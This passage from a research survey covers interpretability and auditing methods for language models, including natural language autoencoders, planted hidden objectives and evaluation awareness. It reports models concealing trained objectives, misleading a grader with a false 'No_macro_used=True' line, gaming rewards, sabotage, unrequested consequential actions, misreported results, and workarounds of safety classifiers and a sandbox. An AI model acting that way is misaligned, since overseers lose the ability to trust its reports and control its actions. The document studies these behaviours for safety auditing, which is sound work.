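In a short final stage of training, a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which made the descriptions more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

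Every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. Later, the scores for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model solved a maths problem fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information useful to an auditor with information that improves the reconstruction more. Their finding supports the objection that reconstruction and explanation are different goals.

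An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged activations over many tokens and described the average. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but harder to find secret words, which were clearest at a single token.

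### Variables that have no name

A description can express a variable that has no one-word name. In the adding network, the format variable could appear as "the answer will be in words". The variables in the network that performed modular addition with a Fourier transform would be much harder to describe, especially for someone who did not already know how the network worked.

Training gives a verbalizer little reward for describing such a variable. If the variable accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, leaving it out lowers the FVE by at most about 0.01. The verbalizer could represent it in a private code, but the warm start and the style penalty discourage this. The warm start also trains the verbalizer to use concepts that Claude selected as relevant, so it might describe an unfamiliar variable in terms of a familiar one that often occurs with it.

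An NLA can reconstruct a variable that its text never mentions. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's early layers, so it may be able to recompute the variable from a good description of the input. Bazzani and Mossing found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens. A high FVE therefore does not show that the text mentions the variables the model uses.

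Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as a backdoor trigger that other methods can detect. They do not know how common such cases are.

A sparse autoencoder has an advantage here because it can return a direction that nobody can name, and researchers can still test what that direction does. They could also look for unnamed variables in the difference between an activation and its NLA reconstruction, much as Wu and Che learned features from what their atlas could not rebuild. But this would miss any variable that the reconstructor recomputed from a description of the input.

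## Tests on models with planted hidden objectives

When an interpretability method finds signs of a hidden aim in a deployed model, researchers have no known answer to check the finding against. They can instead test the method on a model in which they have planted an aim themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a particular flaw, and other people or AI agents investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. The first team can then measure how often investigators using each method identify the flaw.

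### A model that exploits its reward model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a hidden objective that could plausibly arise in ordinary training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores answers as a substitute for human judgement. Reward models have biases, and a language model can get high scores by exploiting them instead of giving good answers.

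Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model with the planted objective, describe its two stages of training. The developers first continued pretraining it on text that included documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it did so.

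The developers held back the other preferences to test what the model had learned. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, and that model also acted on preferences described only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim, doing what reward models rate highly, and not just a list of habits. To win the game, an auditor has to find this aim behind the model's separate behaviors.

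Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective or its training, and three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

Auditors had a large advantage because the training data contained the answer in plain English. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the interpretability tools that won earlier games did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the data. If an aim arose without any document describing it, the auditor would have no such text to find.

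Prompting alone can fail if a model has been thoroughly trained to conceal its objective. Marks and colleagues had some success with prompts that took the model out of its usual role. It revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it completed a description of what was wrong with the assistant. In the Llama version, both rates fell to nearly zero after the researchers trained the model to resist questioning.

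Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies, they found one that fired wherever the model applied a bias. It fired on seemingly unrelated habits, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films and encouraging people to vote, and also on the documents about the invented paper.

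An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the original Llama model it fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so the usual description would not have mentioned reward models. The researchers could recognize its importance because they knew the objective. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

### Automated auditors

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same game many times with different tools and compare the results, whereas a person can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the reward-model game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and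 pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Interpretability tools and data search were key to winning, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder helped find the answer only if its training text included the documents about the invented paper. They suspect that it worked partly as an elaborate search engine for documents that revealed the objective. An auditor preparing such a tool for an unknown objective would need to include text about that objective without knowing what it was.

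In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA, which describes activations in English, could avoid this problem. They trained an NLA and a new sparse autoencoder only on generic text, then gave an agent different combinations of tools. They ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

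The agent found this root cause in 12% of runs when it had the NLA but no training data, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents with only conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never found it. In a typical success, the agent asked the target for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and read the NLA's descriptions of that reply, some of which labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

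The NLA had indirect access to the invented paper because it started as a copy of the target, which had learned about the paper in training. This is a legitimate advantage, since someone auditing a real model could also start from a copy, but it helps only if the model can put its aim into words.

The choice of layer is harder to reproduce in a real audit. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about the objective might have tried only the later layer and found the individual biases but not their cause.

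Agents sometimes did worse when they could search more of the training data. Those limited to the pretraining text usually searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents that could search everything expected the problem to come from fine-tuning, so they mostly searched there.

### AuditBench

Results from one planted objective may not hold for others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some make up sources on AI safety.

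They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder method with only examples of successful concealment or a stronger one that also penalized confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions were to identify the planted behaviour, and at the end it listed 10 candidates. A run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. The results included:

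| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool had the model continue a piece of text as if it were not an assistant, which may have bypassed its training not to reveal its hidden objective in conversation. A second model generated a wide variety of prompts for this tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the three leading techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

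Tools that use the model's activations had mixed effects. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall, partly because the steered models reported flaws they did not have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong behaviours.

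Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they helped with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it read features about AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. The features suggested a topic that the agent rarely asked about otherwise, which is roughly how a discovery method should work.

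Activation oracles did even better on the same model, with 14 successes, and two prompting tools had 15 each. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop and adjust their tools. They had filtered the autoencoder's output in several ways to make it useful, so the improvement might be smaller on a model they hadn't worked with.

### From evidence to the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

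In other cases the agent read the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for faked solutions. Another model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar flaw.

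This is a serious problem for discovery. Features for test formats are easy to recognize as evidence that a model fakes solutions if an auditor already suspects it, but otherwise the auditor has to come up with that explanation among many others. A better agent would probably close some of the gap, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared. Mistaking cheerfulness for sycophancy may be harder to eliminate, because an auditor tends to interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of flaws it already knows.

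### Separating interpretability from good questions

If a model explains its behaviour when asked, an auditor with an interpretability tool may succeed without the tool's help. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by using models trained to differ in how they explain themselves.

Researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each prompt listed 10 facts, and each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these facts. For example, a model might violate the policy only if oversight is low and logging is off. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

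An automated auditor received 10 of a model's decisions, along with the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *Y* is the model's decision on a new input *X*, *W* is the tool's output, *D* is the set of decisions the auditor has already seen, and *V* is the model's own explanation. *I* measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* to someone who already has *X*, *D* and *V*. If the explanation gives the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. If *I* is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

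The auditor's accuracy depended on the kind of explanation the models had learned to give:

| Information added to the 10 decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
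| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model answered truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the only reliable gains came from gradients, which measure how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly, and from relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. These gains were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but about 2% at most for the sparse autoencoder and other readings of activations. Those activation-based tools mainly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them, a weakness that probes share.

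The task is much easier than discovering an unforeseen variable, because the prompt listed by name every fact the rule could use and the tools only had to pick out the relevant ones. An AI research agent tried 78 ways to improve the auditor over about 25 hours, and its best version beat relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

### How training affects detection

AuditBench shows that the way researchers plant a behaviour can matter more than the auditor's tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A study that tested only one kind of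 model could therefore find a tool useful or useless depending on which kind it chose.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original Gemma's and that their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from Gemma's. The damage was smaller when they trained the same rules into new copies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another instead of imitating a single answer.

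It also changed what the logit lens could find. This interpretability tool translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict if they came from the last layer. It improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Pando's poor result for the logit lens may therefore be due partly to the models' weakened general abilities.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They had an AI agent audit 163 of these models three times each, starting from 10 examples of biased answers. All three activation-based tools helped the agent identify the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to identify.

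More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Among models with the racial bias, a refined version of the logit lens produced more bias-related words for those that kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it produced fewer such words for those that kept more of their chat quality (correlation −0.40). Something else about the training could explain these correlations.

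Mixing in ordinary text can remove the trace of narrow fine-tuning, but it can also introduce a new artefact. The medical models had almost no trace to remove, and mixing in chat data made their written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons.

### Planted aims and unforeseen ones

In most of these games, the auditor knew there was something to find. The AuditBench agent could also make 10 guesses, with no penalty for the nine or more that were wrong. An auditor who did the same with an ordinary model would report 10 problems even if the model had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove odd behaviours that Llama already had, and an agent that discovered one of these would get no credit for it.

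In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions that had no planted objective. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified every model correctly, assigning each saboteur a probability of being one above 97% and each benign model a probability below 50%.

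The agent identified only one saboteur in its summary. It had correctly flagged sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but the averages hid this evidence because even the benign models often behaved badly. The human found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The result is encouraging evidence that an audit can distinguish harmful models from harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and the auditor was looking for a specified kind of harm.

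Most of the planted aims were also standard topics in AI safety, such as sycophancy, political bias, sabotage and cheating on tests, so an agent could often guess them without evidence from activations. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. The games therefore test whether auditors can work out which of many known problems a model has. They provide much less evidence about whether auditors can find problems that nobody has described.

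Planted aims could be easier to detect than natural ones because they come from narrow training on a single theme, which can leave a strong trace. The documents used to plant an aim may also give the model a description of it, as the invented Oxford paper did. An aim that developed gradually from rewards on many tasks might be spread over more of the model and have no such description. But developers often train planted models to withstand questioning, and a natural aim might have no such defence. A natural aim might also affect many more of the model's decisions, which would give an auditor more chances to notice it.

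## Unplanned findings in frontier models

Developers audit frontier models, their most capable language models, before releasing them. Nobody plants a goal in these models for auditors to find, so anything they find came from ordinary training. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in English, in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Some results were unexpected, but others confirmed an existing worry, partly because auditors tend to examine transcripts that already concern them.

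### Russian answers to English questions

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The fault was obvious from the replies, but the researchers did not know its cause.

The model replied in Russian to one prompt that mentioned vodka, but that word doesn't seem to have been the trigger. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages mentioned in descriptions of five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They portrayed the user as someone whose "real" first language was not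 English, based on slight and misleading cues.

This suggested a mistake in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses untranslated, the model would have learned to guess each user's original language. The researchers later found such training examples.

This is the best example of an NLA leading researchers to a cause they had not guessed, and the faulty data is good evidence that the lead was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question they could have asked an activation oracle to learn the same thing. But a simpler method might have worked. A program that compared the language of each training prompt with that of its response would have found the faulty pairs, and replies in the wrong language are a fairly strong hint to run one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that older Claude models could often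 guess the causes of behaviours in these case studies, which also suggests that the NLA was not essential.

In a similar case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 to a maths problem although its own written calculations kept giving 24. Before using an NLA to investigate, the researchers suspected that the model had memorized problems with wrong answers.

### A rigged calculation

Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The instructions also included the fact that the user could not see the tool's output, so the model might have been deliberately hiding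 the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. They mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the earlier calculation had more influence.

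The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from but provides less evidence about intent. The conclusion about intent relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and an NLA can leave out information that the model represents. The researchers could have tested the explanation of where 491 came from without looking inside the model, such as by asking for the answer without a tool, then trying a problem too hard for the model to solve unaided and checking whether it reported the tool's result. These tests would not have shown when any thought of deception arose, which was the more surprising part of the finding.

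### Silent reasoning about a grader

During training, an automated grader often scores a model's work. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without macros, which are shorthand instructions that expand into longer ones. It used a macro anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions contained explicit reasoning about a grader, including that the line was a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output.

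The case comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the new model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, an automated pipeline flagged unusual training transcripts for examination.

A reviewer could have caught the violation by reading the script, which contained both the macro and the false statement. The NLA also pointed to a plausible motive, but a line falsely declaring that a rule was followed already suggests an attempt to satisfy some kind of check.

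Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with the odd-or-even experiment described earlier, which they took from work by Nitishinskaya and Schoen. When the system prompt left out the formula rewarding even numbers, the model always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. When the prompt included the formula, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions stated that even numbers were rewarded and that the prompt might be an alignment test, and they showed the model still considering both odd and even answers.

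Removing the formula was enough to show, without access to activations, that it caused the even answers. Steering with the edited descriptions added evidence that they captured something the model used. Every steered answer was still a number, so the intervention had not simply disrupted the model. But the behaviour was fragile, and changing the size of the reward altered it dramatically. This experiment and the macro case both confirmed researchers' existing concern that models trained on rewards may try to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

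### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

A safety test is most informative if the model behaves as it would in real use. Recent Claude models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, so Anthropic already knew about evaluation awareness. It did not yet know how often a model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it.

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

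To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another language model judged whether each description referred to a test. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions was judged to refer to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

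Even a very low error rate can matter under this rule. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would wrongly count as aware. The researchers therefore also applied the measure to 50 real transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work. It flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

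The researchers then tested seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Measured awareness was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

The 5% threshold is rough. Finding 2 cases in 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so a score slightly above 5% may mean little. The result for SWE-bench Verified is harder to dismiss, and some descriptions named the benchmark. However, recognizing a well-known set of coding problems is different from suspecting a test of honesty.

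Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked a measure of this belief against three changes that should affect it, including the change from evaluations to real use. The measure moved as predicted each time.

The researchers also used steering. They built a direction from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and those on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations, adding this direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. This held even for GPQA Diamond and MMLU, two question-answering benchmarks on which the model did not mention a test. But the NLA's input was the same activations that the researchers had altered. The experiment therefore shows that the NLA can detect this direction when someone adds it, which is weaker evidence that its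 descriptions of unaltered activations are correct.

The third change was to make the prompts more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Across 11 evaluations, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial-looking prompts also applies here.

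The measure did worst on the blackmail test, where it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed suspicion. This failure is important because the blackmail test was the only evaluation where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, which gave researchers a rare chance to check the measure against the model's own words. One reason for the failure is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If the relevant passage made up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. But taking more samples would not solve the whole problem, because even descriptions of tokens right beside the open statements did not mention a test.

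Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

The paper also discusses simpler ways to detect evaluation awareness. A researcher could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but the question might prompt it to combine clues it had not considered before, and a deceptive model might lie. A linear probe avoids both problems, and it might well be enough for tracking evaluation awareness, since researchers can already name the concept and build examples of it. An NLA is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

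### Findings in later system cards

By September 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that used an NLA to look for differences between what a model represented and what it wrote. The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

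The card lists ten patterns. Several were familiar, such as unspoken evaluation awareness, attention to a hidden grader, and inventing information while internally representing it as invented. In one example, the NLA's descriptions referred to a long simulated conversation about emotional support as a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned graders.

Other patterns were less predictable. Sometimes the model took a consequential action that the user had not requested, while the descriptions represented the user as having approved it. If that reading is right, the model wrongly believed it had permission, and developers would need a different remedy than if it had knowingly overstepped. In other transcripts, the model wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action after the descriptions suggested it had already decided. Anthropic judged the patterns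 as a whole consistent with earlier models and found no sign of a significant misalignment problem.

The investigator started from flagged transcripts, so it could explain suspicious behaviour but was unlikely to find problems in transcripts that looked normal. Some of the most concrete incidents in the card came from observing the model's behaviour. Monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. However, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which gives auditors a reason to examine activations as well.

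The earlier card for Mythos Preview contains a more surprising result. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, steering the model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative emotions made it take fewer. Researchers had built the emotion directions from stories about characters with particular feelings, so they had chosen the variables in advance and only the effect was unexpected.

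In November 2026, Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines results from their system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

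These figures can't be compared with the 26% for SWE-bench Verified because that figure came from different transcripts and a different scoring rule. They also measure a concern that Anthropic had already defined. The post criticizes the card for leaving the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear and giving little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour. Anthropic had acknowledged part of this uncertainty in August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

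*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a programming environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's changed only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment and one rather obvious hint. While reading the results, the author also unexpectedly found that Fable 5.2 had sometimes claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code. These claims were convincing enough that the author at first thought the grader was raising false alarms.

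Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognized a scenario as artificial. It took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that blackmailing Kyle was the solution to the puzzle. This was surprising because a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research had found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert actions. Auditors therefore cannot infer from a high rate of evaluation awareness whether a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

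### How laboratories select cases

Anthropic built the NLAs, trained the Claude models, ran the audits and chose which examples to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented their case studies to familiarize readers with the method, and the card for Mythos 5.1 introduces its ten patterns as "some interesting behaviors". Neither set is a random sample of what the tools produced. A paper describing three correct leads would look much the same whether the auditors had followed only those three or 50.

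This selection makes it hard to estimate how often an NLA leads to a real discovery but does not cast doubt on findings with strong independent support, such as the mistranslated training data. Anthropic also published unfavourable results, including the failure on the blackmail test and the trouble reproducing the odd-or-even experiment. It has released code and NLAs for several open models, so outside researchers can measure the success rate on those models.

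## Whether a goal or a deceptive strategy would appear as a variable

Audits of frontier models have mostly found representations of things like a grader or a test at one point in a task. A goal would have to influence many decisions, and a network could contain one in several forms. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

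### Forms a goal could take

The simplest form is an explicit target, a pattern of activations that specifies what the model will do next. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found one in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming. They gave the model short lists of tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. To find where it represented the next task, they copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from a prompt in one programming language to a prompt in another. They selected 122 heads whose copied outputs led the model to start the first prompt's task in the second prompt's language. Given only the sum of these heads' outputs, the model could describe the next task in English. Descriptions based on outputs from three tokens before the task began were at least partly right about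 90% of the time.

The model doesn't seem to carry this target from token to token as it writes. Each pass to a later token uses up a layer, and the task becomes readable only at about layer 40 of 64, so a target carried this way would run out of layers after about 24 tokens. In practice, it often lasted well beyond 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far. When they made a larger set of 250 heads read a different list, the model switched to the next task on that list about 94% of the time. A prompt would not normally contain a hidden goal, so the model would have to reconstruct the goal from its weights, and nobody knows whether the same heads would carry it.

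NLAs and sparse dictionaries could in principle find an explicit target, because both examine activations one token at a time. But they could miss it if applied in the wrong place. Sen Sharma and colleagues' readout did not work when they tried it on the full activations of the same layers.

A goal could also be a trait or persona, which makes many behaviours more likely without specifying an outcome. The toxic persona in GPT-4o is an example. Comparing a model before and after training is a good way to find traits, because a trait may be active on almost every prompt and so differ more between the two models than between prompts.

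A third possibility is a value estimate, a number for how well things are likely to go, which the model acts to increase. It would vary continuously and rarely be zero, so a sparse dictionary might split it into many features. A learned causal model with continuous factors would fit it better, but researchers have tried that method only on tiny networks. Causal differentiating concepts could also find it if differences in the estimate separated the recorded answers.

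A network may contain no goal, only many habits that look like one from outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult unit tests, which raises its score even if it has no representation of a score or of anyone keeping it. A discovery method might find the separate habits, but no variable would connect them.

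It can be hard to distinguish a habit from a goal by behavior alone. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. In one version, they added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model may have represented the key as something worth having, or it may have learned that players in such games collect keys. Probes trained on labelled grids recovered the approximate position of the goal square from the model's activations.

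### Defining a goal by what would change the behaviour

Some researchers define goals by their causal role, whatever form they take inside the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

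In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose a researcher changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will head left.

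The mouse will also respond to changes in the ice, which affects where the mouse ends up. To find out whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the researcher can make whether it gets the cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such experiments can correctly identify a system's decisions and what those decisions optimize, under assumptions that include perfectly rational agents. But the researcher has to supply the variables and a way to set each one, so the algorithm could not reveal that a mouse wants cheese if the researcher had not thought to include a variable for the cheese.

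Their definition also generally excludes a trained policy whose weights no longer change, because it would need retraining to adapt. The policy and its training process together do count as an agent. A language model may be a partial exception, since a prompt can state that the model's actions now have different consequences.

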